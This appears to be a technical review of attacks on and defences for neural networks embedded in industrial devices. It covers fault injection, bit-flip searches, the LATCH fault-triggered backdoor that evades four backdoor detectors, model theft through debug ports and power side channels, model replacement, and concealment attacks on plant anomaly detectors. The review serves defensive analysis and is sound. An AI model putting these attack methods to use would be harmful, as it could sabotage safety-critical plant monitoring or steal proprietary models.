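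Lasers are more precise, but the attacker has to open the chip. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) aimed a laser at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller. While the processor was reading a word, they could change almost any chosen bit of it from 0 to 1, but not from 1 to 0. The flash contents did not change, so an investigator who later compared them with the original file would find no difference.

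Rowhammer causes physical memory faults using only software. A PC's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows can disturb neighbouring rows until their bits flip. Microcontrollers usually keep model weights in flash or static memory, which work differently, so this attack mainly concerns industrial PCs and embedded graphics processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on Nvidia graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, in which the bit flips lowered model accuracy by up to 80%. Jetson modules use another type of memory, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The attacker also has to run code on the machine, and may then find it easier to overwrite the model file.

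Skipping an instruction can help an attacker as much as changing a weight. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a glitch made the loop that computes the class probabilities exit after its first pass. The model then assigned every input to the first class. If the first class in the pump's network is "healthy", one skipped instruction hides a failing bearing. A developer could make the same fault cause a false alarm instead by listing "failing" first, without extra hardware or computation.

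### What one flipped bit does

In the quantization example, the weight 0.30 became the integer 38, or 00100110 in binary. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit turns 38 into 38 − 128 = −90, so the weight changes from 0.299 to −0.709. This is the largest change a single flip can make to a weight in this layer. Flipping the lowest bit gives 39, or 0.307, which hardly matters.

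A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is

1.fraction × 2^(E − 127)

where E is the number that the exponent bits represent. Since 0.30 = 1.2 × 2^(−2), E is 125, or 01111101. Flipping the top exponent bit raises E to 253, and the weight becomes 1.2 × 2^126, or about 1.0 × 10^38. In a unit that adds up 100 weighted inputs, the 8-bit flip shifts the sum by about 1 if the input is 1. The floating-point flip swamps the other 99 terms.

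Nearly every trained weight is vulnerable to this flip, because any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that bit position. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) found in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* that more than 99.9% of the parameters in the networks they examined were below 2. For weights between 1 and 2, the same flip produces infinity or "not a number", a special code that spreads through every sum it enters.

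In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, so 22 random flips across such weights have an even chance of hitting at least one. An 8-bit integer weight has no comparable bit, but an 8-bit model may still contain larger integers. TensorFlow Lite, for example, stores biases, the constants added to each sum, as 32-bit integers. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues simulated bit flips in pruned 8-bit networks, only the bias parameters remained sensitive.

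### One pulse, four number formats

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared how four image networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) withstand physical faults when their weights are stored as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They loaded the weights, 4 MB at a time, into a memory chip on a separate board, applied one electromagnetic pulse, and read the weights back. They then tested the resulting 352 damaged models on 4,096 ImageNet pictures, using a desktop graphics card.

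The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Guessing gives 0.1%.

| Network | Format | No fault | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 | 16-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
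| VGG-11 | 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

The accuracy of all three ResNets fell to about chance in both floating-point formats. The pulse flipped 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format, so the number of flips doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between formats. In the 32-bit models, about 1.3% of the weights became "not a number".

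According to the abstract, 8-bit VGG-11 keeps around 70% accuracy, but only when the pulse hits the middle of the network. One layer there takes up about 98 MB, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse altered only 0.6% of its weights. The pump's whole network takes up 250 kB, so a similar pulse could damage all its layers at once, including the sensitive first ones. ResNet-18 is therefore a better guide to what would happen, and 8-bit storage did not protect it. Breier and colleagues also cite an experiment on 8-bit models by Goswami and colleagues (2025), in which lightweight networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy and larger ones lost less.

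Their explanation for the integers' advantage is incomplete. The pulse left many bytes at 11111111 or 11111110, and they write that such a byte sets an integer weight to its maximum. But in the two's complement format they describe, these bytes represent −1 and −2, which are close to zero. The pulse therefore had nearly the same effect as pruning those weights, which made up 7.1% of the bytes in the 8-bit models. A memory chip whose faults tend to produce 01111111, or 127, might do more damage, so the results could overstate the integer formats' advantage.

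The separate memory chip also limits what the experiment shows. Many microcontrollers store model weights in flash on the same chip as the processor, where a coil would disturb both. In this experiment the coil did not disturb the graphics card, so the results don't cover faults that make a processor skip instructions.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Each pulse flipped at least two million bits. An attacker who can choose the bits needs far fewer, as Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed in simulation. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%. A hundred random flips cost 0.6 percentage points. The search repeats three steps:

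1. Estimate from the gradients how much the model's error would change if each bit flipped.
2. In each layer, flip the most promising bit, record the error and undo the flip.
3. Make the flip permanent in the layer where the error rose most.

ResNet-20, with about 270,000 weights, is close in size to the pump's network. When it was quantized to 8 bits, flipping 7 to 17 chosen bits reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to about chance, and at 4 bits, flipping 7 to 12 was enough. Quantization therefore protects a model much better against random bit flips than against chosen ones.

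Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, measured how unevenly the damage from bit flips is spread across a model's weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the estimated damage from flipping top bits. The most sensitive weight mattered at least 10,000 times as much as the median one, so a random flip usually hits a weight that has little effect.

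A real attacker has less choice of which bits to flip than the simulated one. Rowhammer flips only certain memory cells, each in a certain direction, so the search described in *DeepHammer* (2020) skips every bit for which the computer's memory has no suitable cell. Dumont and colleagues' laser could turn 38 into −90 but not the reverse. The attacker must also know the model's weights to work out which bits to flip.

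Background radiation and electrical noise from motors and drives cause faults at random locations. Engineers can estimate the risk from such accidents by flipping random bits and measuring the loss of accuracy, but they can learn almost nothing about attacks from this test. A model that loses 0.6 points of accuracy after 100 random flips may be useless after 13 flips chosen by an attacker.

Telling the two apart afterwards is harder. Breier and colleagues found that pulses at one position corrupted the same addresses for days, even after the researchers switched the power off and on. Repeated damage at the same addresses is therefore unlikely to come from radiation, though a worn memory cell can also cause it.

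### Does pruning make faults worse?

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues simulated single bit flips in three networks that label every pixel of a road scene, and measured the share of pixels whose class changed. Pruning raised the average share per flip from 4.21% to 6.16% in the most heavily pruned network, but only from 2.55% to 2.87% in the least pruned. An earlier simulation, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), suggests one reason. Pruning removes weights close to zero, so a larger share of the remaining weights lies between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit does the most harm. This explanation applies only to floating-point numbers, but Breier and colleagues cite a simulation by Guillemé and colleagues (2025) in which pruning also made 8-bit networks more sensitive.

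A smaller network also has fewer bits that radiation can flip. The most heavily pruned network shrank from 31.14 million parameters to 0.32 million, about a 97th of its size, while the average damage per flip rose by a factor of 1.46. If every bit is equally likely to flip, accidental damage falls to about a 66th, though this estimate is rough because sensitivity varies greatly between layers. Removing unimportant bits does not hinder an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

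Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and set a growing share of its remaining weights to zero. With 40% of them at zero, the unpruned network was 70% accurate on average, the version with 40% of its weights pruned was 94% accurate, and the version with 80% pruned was 72% accurate. The standard deviation across five runs was 31 points for the unpruned network, so these differences mean little. Setting a weight to zero is also a much milder fault than changing it from 0.30 to 10^38. The paper also found that networks with adversarial training, the usual defence against manipulated inputs, lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, which may matter more to industrial plants than the pruning result.

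Overall, the experiments suggest that 8-bit integers tolerate accidental faults better than floating point. On hardware, going down to 4 bits lost some of that benefit because one corrupted byte then damages two weights. Pruning makes each flip more harmful, but the gain from 8-bit storage can outweigh this. In the most heavily pruned network, quantization cut the average damage per flip from 6.16% to 0.76%, well below the original network's 4.21%. Neither pruning nor quantization offers much protection against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

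### A fault that sets off a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues combined fault injection with a planted backdoor in an attack they call LATCH. A single wrong number inside the network's calculation triggers the backdoor, so the attacker does not change the input. They prepared small 8-bit image networks that output "class 7" whenever one intermediate value is unusually high. They ran the networks on microcontrollers with a Cortex-M4 processor, a common design from Arm, and used a pulse or a voltage glitch to create that value.

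The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault.

| Where the fault struck | Pictures | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of the input | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| One multiplication instruction in the second layer | Digits | 13.0% | – |
| Second layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

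Whenever the fault occurred, the network gave the attacker's class. The paper therefore reports a 100% attack success rate, but this excludes attempts that failed to cause the fault. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a coil would need about 17 attempts on average to get one wrong answer. The voltage glitches were more reliable, but they were tested on a board made for such experiments. The same faults did not disturb networks without the backdoor.

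Four detectors were tested on the backdoors: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering and ABS. When the trigger was an input pixel, all four found the backdoor in the digit network and three found it in the CIFAR-10 network. When the trigger was in the second layer, only Activation Clustering found the backdoor in the digit network, and none found it in the CIFAR-10 network. Neural Cleanse and STRIP, for example, only test changes to the input.

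LATCH requires someone to insert the backdoor before the device reaches the plant. Someone who has practised on an identical board must then be beside the device with suitable equipment while the model runs. In the experiments, the researchers added signals to the program to mark when the targeted calculation began. They acknowledge that the attack is harder without these signals, and leave more realistic timing methods to future work.

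Each fault also changes only one answer. The pump's network produces four answers a second, so an attacker who succeeds 13% of the time would falsify about one every two seconds. A control program that waits for several matching results would be little affected. A camera that inspects each casting only once is more vulnerable, because a single wrong answer can let a cracked part through.

Hommes and colleagues planted some of the backdoors by editing the finished 8-bit weights, without any training. A byte-by-byte comparison with the supplier's original would reveal these edits, but not a backdoor trained into the original.

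### Protection and what it costs

The traditional remedy is to run three copies of a calculation and take the majority answer. Three copies of the pump's weights would need 750 kB, more than the 512 kB of flash in the earlier example. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) proposed copying only selected channels (groups of units), which needs much less redundancy. Permanent faults had reduced the accuracy of their unprotected quantized networks by up to 10%. Guillemé and colleagues also used selective copies, and according to Breier and colleagues this improved fault tolerance by about 96% over an unprotected network.

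Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the device find and repair a flipped one. Rahaman and Bhunia estimated that covering every weight would take 12% to 20% of the model's memory, which is 30 to 50 kB for the pump. They protected only the most sensitive 1% of weights and hid the extra bits in the low-order bits of unimportant weights, so the model didn't grow. With this protection, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 still fell to chance by 300 chosen flips. After ten epochs of retraining to spread the sensitivity more evenly, the model survived 300 flips in all three training runs and 500 in two of them. They assumed that error correction would repair every flip in a protected bit but didn't run it, so a real memory might do worse. The title of *GPUThor* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that exploits graphics processors with error-correcting memory, so error correction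 isn't a complete defence there either.

Checksums use fewer resources but only detect changes. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, which stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights and checks it while the model is in use. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks, added about 1% to the computation and used 5.6 kB of memory. At the same ratio of memory to network size, the pump's network would need about 120 bytes. After detecting a change, the device needs a safe response, such as reloading the weights from a protected copy or telling the PLC to ignore the model. A checksum on the weights cannot detect LATCH or a skipped instruction, because neither changes the stored weights.

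To catch faults in the calculation itself, Hommes and colleagues had the chip carry out an operation twice, disguised with different random numbers each time, and compare the results. They protected the copying of the input this way and fired 500 pulses at the chip during that step. The check raised an alarm in 21.4% of cases, and no pulse produced an undetected fault. Two well-timed faults could still defeat the check, although the team's equipment could not deliver them quickly enough.

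The same protection for the network's central multiplication instruction replaces one instruction with ten, and Hommes and colleagues expect it to slow the model by about a factor of ten. If the pump's network normally takes 20 milliseconds, it would then take about 200, which still fits into the 250 milliseconds between results. A model that normally takes 3 milliseconds would take about 30, which is too long for a 10-millisecond PLC cycle.

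### Who gets close enough

None of these experiments took place in a working plant or measured who can reach the devices in one. Hommes and colleagues consider physical access a reasonable assumption because embedded devices often stand in accessible places. That is true of an unstaffed pumping station, but less so of a locked cabinet in a supervised hall. A sealed housing also keeps a coil away from the chip.

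A maintenance contractor is a more plausible attacker than a burglar, because contractors open cabinets as part of their job and can return if the first attempt fails. But anyone with physical access to the device has simpler options, so fault injection makes most sense when the device rejects unauthorized software and the attacker wants to leave no trace. Locking the programming port but not the cabinet may therefore lead an attacker to use fault injection.

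## Experiments in copying or replacing a model on a device

An attacker with access to a device can copy its model or install a different one. On a poorly protected device, both are much easier than disturbing the chip with a pulse timed to a single instruction.

### What a copy is worth

A competitor could sell a copied model or build it into a rival product. Collecting recordings of failing bearings was the costly part of developing the pump's model, and the weights contain much of what the network learned from those recordings.

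A copied model can also reveal information about the industrial process. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) describes two attacks on training data. Model inversion reconstructs examples that resemble the data, and membership inference determines whether a particular recording was part of it. The experiments the paper reviews used photographs and readings from wearable sensors, so it is unclear how much either attack would reveal about a plant. Quantization parameters also leak a little information. In the earlier example, a scale of 6/255 and a zero point of −128 show that the calibration values ran from 0 to 6. If an anomaly detector takes pressure readings as its input, these two numbers reveal the plant's normal pressure range.

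The copy can also help an attacker prepare inputs that fool every identical device. A rough copy is often enough for this and for resale, so an attacker may succeed without recovering the exact weights.

### Reading the memory

Developers use a debugging port to load programs and look for errors. If the maker leaves this port open on the finished product, an attacker can read the whole flash memory, including the weights, scales and zero points. At one megabit a second, reading the pump's 250 kB of weights would take two seconds. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a team that carried out such attacks on devices from Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. They rate the severity at 4.6 out of ten, slightly above the 4.2 they give side-channel attacks, because reading a port is less complex than a side-channel attack.

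The attacker then has an exact copy of the deployed model, but in a form that can only be run. Compilation gives little protection at this point, because the attacker can often convert the model back into a form that lets them calculate gradients. REOM, a tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, did this for 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models from real applications. Evasion attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for black-box attacks.

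The large surveys of copied models concern phones. In one described in the review, researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Unpacking the apps had a success rate of 48.8%, while methods that relied on working memory or side channels often failed outside the laboratory. These figures don't apply to pump sensors, because a sensor's maker can lock the port, while an app's maker has to give every customer the file containing the model.

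### Querying for a copy

A surrogate model copies the device's behaviour. In the 50,000-query attack described earlier, the attacker collected all the answers before training the surrogate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach, in which the attacker uses the answers so far to choose more informative inputs. Success is measured by fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the target.

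An attacker can in principle work out the weights of a network that uses ReLU by querying it. The slope of the network's output changes wherever a unit's weighted sum crosses zero, and an attacker who finds enough of these points can calculate the weights. However, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that such methods typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and target fairly small or simple networks. The output of an 8-bit model moves in steps, which probably hide the changes in slope, so compression offers some protection against this attack.

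### How power use reveals a weight

Even if the maker locks the memory, the chip must calculate with the weights, and its power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it handles. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input, and its power use rises with the number of ones in the binary result. With inputs of 1 and 2, a weight of 3 gives 3 and 6, and a weight of 5 gives 5 and 10. All four results contain two ones, so the attacker can't tell the two weights apart. With an input of 3, the results are 9 (1001) and 15 (1111), so the weight of 5 draws more power.

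Measurements are noisy, so the attacker records the power use of many runs. Each recording is called a trace. For every candidate weight, the attacker predicts how the power use would vary from run to run, then keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the traces. Because the chip adds up its products one after another, the attacker can recover the first weight, use it to calculate the first partial sum, recover the second weight, and continue through the network layer by layer.

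Some weights, such as 3 and 6, look the same to the attacker. Their products with any given input have the same number of ones in binary, because doubling a binary number only appends a zero. The attacker has to tell such pairs apart later, from their effect on the following sums.

### Microcontrollers, Jetsons and the Edge TPU

In CSI NN, an early demonstration published in 2019, Batina and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of two microcontrollers, an Arm Cortex-M3 and an Atmel ATmega328P. From these measurements they recovered the number of layers and units, the activation functions, the number of classes and the weights, according to Huckelberry and colleagues. A later attack, Leaky Nets, recovered weights and biases from the power use of several microcontrollers. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) lists similar attacks on reconfigurable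 chips. Some of these recovered the network's inputs instead of its weights. On an inspection camera, those inputs would be pictures of the product.

Graphics processors are harder targets because they run many calculations at once. Early attacks recovered only the architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of the layers. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used magnetic emissions to recover the architecture and then prepared transfer attacks on the reconstructed network. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined timing with electromagnetic measurements to tell architectures apart on a Jetson Nano.

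In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights and biases from two Jetson devices. Their attacker knows the architecture, opens the device, places a probe over the chip and practises on an identical device first. If the weights are 8-bit integers, the attacker should also be able to choose the inputs. On the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit floating-point weights, collecting the traces took 10 days and aligning them took another one or two. On the newer Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, each step took one day. The two devices differ in more than their number format, so the shorter time isn't evidence that 8-bit models leak more.

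After that, the analysis took about five minutes per 8-bit weight. At that rate, the pump's 250,000 weights would take 2.4 years on one computer, or about nine days on a hundred. Horvath and colleagues consider models of moderate size well within the reach of an attacker with ample resources. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

Google's Edge TPU is a small accelerator chip that runs 8-bit models. TPUXtract, an attack on this chip, recovers each layer's settings, such as its type and size, but not its weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs. *Kraken* (2026) covers electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, both from right beside the chip and from a distance. If distant measurements become practical, a closed housing will offer less protection.

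### Copying every layer

Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They say that earlier work covered toy examples or at most the first two layers of larger networks, and that BarraCUDA used random weights. Three of BarraCUDA's own authors also worked on this later paper.

The researchers simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements to find out how hard a complete copy would be. The target networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers and classified CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. The row for AES, a standard encryption method, shows how many were needed to recover the exact key.

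| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 (key bytes) | fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. Making an exact copy was much harder than making an accurate one. Even with 150,000 traces, some of the small network's weights were wrong.

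Floating-point rounding causes part of the difficulty. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a sum of 8 leaves it at 8. Two candidate weights that differ slightly then produce the same sum and the same power use. By the second weight of a group, neighbouring candidates gave identical sums about half the time.

The other cause is that a network's intermediate values vary less in its deeper layers. If an input to a unit is always zero, the traces contain no information about that input's weight. That weight doesn't affect the network's output either, which partly explains why an inexact copy can be as accurate as the original. Realistic inputs helped the attacker because random ones produced less variety in the deep layers. Someone attacking the pump's network would therefore want real vibration recordings.

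Noise sharply increased the number of traces needed. Qaiss and colleagues calibrated a realistic noise level against BarraCUDA, and at that level the first layer alone needed more than ten million traces. A network that takes 20 milliseconds per run would need 56 hours to produce that many.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for the pump's network, although the loss of variety in deep layers remains a problem. A microcontroller adds 8-bit products as exact integers, so the rounding problem largely disappears. Each weight also has only 256 possible values, compared with roughly 35,000 in the simulation. Microcontrollers work through a network in a fixed order, which makes their traces easier to align than those of a graphics processor.

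An incomplete copy can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered early layers and retrained the rest, which took less training data than training a surrogate from scratch. Evasion attacks developed on the resulting model also transferred better to the target.

### One copied model and many devices

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker can do to other devices after extracting the model from one. It considers phone apps and tests image networks. The attacker unpacks the app on their own phone, studies the model with full knowledge of its weights and defences, and prepares inputs that fool the same app on other phones. Adversarial training, which helped in the experiments described earlier, stopped none of these attacks.

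Their remedy, VeilNN, gives each device its own version of the model. It works in three steps:

1. It inserts groups of extra units whose contributions cancel out, so the next layer receives the same values as before.
2. It slightly changes the strengths of the patterns that make up a layer's weights, by different random amounts for each copy.
3. It splits, adds and merges layers, so that the copies also differ in structure.

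In tests of VeilNN, an attacker with one altered copy of the model fooled the other copies 45.5% of the time, while an attacker with the supplier's original model succeeded 80.0% of the time. The average defence success was 49.19%, meaning that about half of the attacks still worked. The supplier could instead retrain a separate model for every device, but this defence was somewhat weaker. As the attacks grew stronger, the share that failed dropped from 56.9% to 35.3% with VeilNN and from 44.3% to 29.8% with retraining. VeilNN also spares the supplier the repeated training.

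On average, the method lowered accuracy by 3.29% at the recommended strengths. Zhang and colleagues do not report in the main paper how much more memory, time or energy it uses, although extra units and layers need all three. On the pump's microcontroller, the firmware has to fit into the 262 kB that the weights leave free. Quantization might also undo some of the variation. If the supplier changes a weight by a tenth of a quantization step before rounding, the stored integer changes only about one time in ten.

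VeilNN also increases the testing needed, which is a drawback for industrial buyers. If 1,000 identical pumps all run the same model, a supplier can test it thoroughly once and apply the result to every pump. With VeilNN, each pump has a different model that would need its own test, because each could behave differently near the boundary between "worn" and "failing".

### Replacing the model

An attacker who can write to the device's memory can install a model that always returns "healthy". The control program in the PLC stays the same, so engineers who compare it with their backup find no difference. An attacker can also install such a model if the device accepts unsigned model files over the network or from a memory card.

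A test with a damaged bearing would expose such a crude replacement. An attacker who has also copied the original can make a more convincing one. Huckelberry and colleagues note that such an attacker can alter weights in place or change the code that prepares the input. Without a copy, the attacker might only be able to overwrite the whole firmware. Locking the memory against reading therefore also makes a convincing replacement harder to make.

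DeepPayload, a 2021 attack reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, adds a backdoor to a compiled model without retraining it or using its training data. The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps, and the backdoor recognized its trigger up to 93.5% of the time. Another team changed only the code that prepares pictures for the model, and its attack succeeded in 81.6% of 320 apps. At the pump, preparation code that halves every frequency strength could make a failing bearing look healthy without changing the model file. Swapping two entries in the list of classes would be an even simpler attack. A signature therefore has to cover the preparation code, the scales and the list of classes as well as the weights.

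### Protecting the file

**Readout protection** is a setting that closes the debugging port. In the design Huckelberry and colleagues describe, the highest level blocks all reading of flash and working memory through the port but still allows firmware updates. The chip enforces the setting in hardware, so the model runs no slower. Some chips also offer execute-only memory, from which the processor can fetch instructions but not read data. This protects the program but not an ordinary table of weights, which is data and has to be stored elsewhere.

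**Secure boot** checks the firmware each time the device starts. The maker signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip verifies the signature with a public key fixed in its hardware. Huckelberry and colleagues consider secure boot accessible even on small devices, although fault injection can sometimes bypass the check. Secure boot doesn't detect changes made between restarts, and a pump sensor may run for a year without restarting. IoTCloak, a 2025 defence for Cortex-M microcontrollers, helps detect such changes. It uses the processor's watchpoints, normally a debugging aid, to catch attempts to overwrite the model, and calculates checksums for data that the watchpoints can't cover.

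If model updates arrive separately from the firmware, each model file needs its own signature. Common signatures are 64 bytes, which is negligible beside 250 kB of weights, and the device checks them only when it loads a file. The device should also compare version numbers, or an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known weakness and a valid signature. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the supplier could have signed a model that already contained a backdoor.

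Encrypted weights are useless to someone who copies a memory card, but the device has to decrypt them before use. The pump's microcontroller might not have the 250 kB of working memory needed to hold them all, so it might have to decrypt them layer by layer for every result. If decryption took 50 clock cycles per byte on a 120 MHz processor, it would add about 100 milliseconds to each calculation. This fits within the pump's 250 milliseconds but not within a 10-millisecond PLC cycle, and it would drain a battery much faster. Huckelberry and colleagues think that memory encryption is probably beyond chips of this size. A chip with a built-in encryption circuit would decrypt the weights faster than in this example.

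### Trusted execution, attestation and masking

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that ordinary software cannot read. Arm's version, TrustZone, is not available on its smallest designs, the Cortex-M0 and M0+. TrustZone also doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker who taps the connection to external memory may still read the weights. The protected area is usually too small for a whole network, so designers put only part of the model there. Of the 44 defences reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 15 take this approach.

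One of these, TSQP (2025), is made for quantized models and keeps certain scales in the protected area. An attacker who sees the integer 38 outside that area cannot tell whether it represents 0.30 or 3.0. Scales take up very little memory, which makes the idea attractive for small devices. But an attacker can still tell from the integers how large the weights in a layer are relative to each other, and with some data could probably estimate the missing scales. TSQP adds a second measure that makes the parameters less recognizable.

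Attestation lets a device prove to another computer what it is running. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) proposes two signed tokens, one for the device and one for the model. A plant server could reject results from a sensor whose token doesn't match the approved model. Attestation detects a replacement but doesn't prevent it, and it needs a server or controller to check the tokens.

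None of these measures stops a side-channel attack. The usual defence is masking, which combines intermediate values with random numbers so that power use no longer depends on the weights. Huckelberry and colleagues cite research in which masking, in the worst case, took more than seven times as many clock cycles and eleven times as much working memory. At that rate, a network that runs in 20 milliseconds would need at least 140 milliseconds, and one that uses 40 kB of working memory would need 440 kB, more than most microcontrollers have. Randomly varying the supply voltage adds less overhead, and in one test it kept an encryption key secret from attackers with 200,000 traces, but few ordinary microcontrollers include the circuitry for it.

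Readout protection, secure boot and signed files are the only practical defences for a small chip. They stop an intruder who plugs a cable into the device, but not a laboratory that has bought an identical pump and can spend weeks measuring it.

### What a review of 71 papers left out

Tsiatsikas and colleagues collected research from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on the user's device. The 71 works they collected appear to consist of 17 attack papers, 44 defence papers and 10 earlier surveys. According to the abstract, half the defences address intellectual property, mainly stolen models, but their own count is 27 of 44, or 61%. Only 4 of the 17 attack papers concern model theft. Another 6, or 35%, concern adversarial attacks (mostly evasion), for which the review found no defence papers.

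Such defences exist. Costa and Pinto tested some on quantized networks, as did Guesmi and colleagues. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe FakeNN, one of their 44 papers, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but in their summary they count it only as a defence against theft.

The search method explains much of the gap. The search covered a single database and required a phrase such as "on-device inference", "mobile AI" or "TinyML" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper on robust quantized networks may contain none of these. The search for defences also left out "robustness" and "adversarial training", but the parallel search for attacks included "adversarial" and could have found some of the same papers. The required device phrases therefore probably excluded more papers than the missing defence terms did.

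The review's set of 17 attack papers has similar gaps. It includes only two physical attacks, both based on timing, and leaves out CSI NN and BarraCUDA. The finding that defence research concentrates on theft therefore holds only for papers that use the review's vocabulary. The review classes only two of the 44 defences, the dual attestation scheme and IoTCloak, as made for TinyML. Both protect the model against tampering.

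## Tests on industrial plants and process data

Most of the experiments described so far used public collections of unrelated photographs, but the readings in a plant depend on each other. When a pump starts, for example, the flow rises and a tank begins to fill. An anomaly detector learns such relationships from normal operation, so an attacker who falsifies one reading may have to falsify others to keep them consistent. Researchers have used water plants built for experiments to measure how many readings an attacker has to falsify.

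### Which sensors an attacker needs

An autoencoder is a neural network that typically squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. If it has learned only from normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings accurately and abnormal ones badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that averages the squared errors over all n sensors:

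error = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the reading of sensor i and r̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. The detector raises an alarm when the error, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the value that 99.5% of the errors stayed below during training.

Suppose four flow meters sit along one pipe and normally show the same value. An autoencoder that compresses the four readings into one number would learn to return their average for every meter. If an attacker opens a drain valve after the first meter, the readings change from 10 at every meter to 10, 7, 7 and 7. Their average is 7.75, so the mean squared error is (2.25² + 3 × 0.75²)/4 = 1.69. With a threshold of 1, the detector raises an alarm unless the attacker also falsifies some of the readings.

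| What the attacker falsifies | Readings sent to the detector | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 7, 7, 7 | 1.69 |
| Meter 2, with its old value | 10, 10, 7, 7 | 2.25 |
| Meter 2, with the best possible value | 10, 8, 7, 7 | 1.50 |
| Meter 1, slightly | 9, 7, 7, 7 | 0.75 |
| Meters 2, 3 and 4, with their old values | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

Replaying an old value at meter 2 increases the error, and even the best false value there leaves it above the threshold. At meter 1, changing the reading from 10 to 9 is enough to bring the error below the threshold. Averaging squared errors across sensors also dilutes a single large error. With 82 sensors, one sensor's squared error must exceed 82 times the threshold to set off the alarm by itself.

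### Two test plants and a simulation

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down treatment plant with six stages. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) uses a public 11-day recording of the plant. Experimenters ran it normally for seven days and carried out 36 attacks over the other four, trying to empty or overfill tanks, burst pipes or stop the filtration. The recording contains sensor readings and the states of pumps and valves, extracted from the plant's network traffic.

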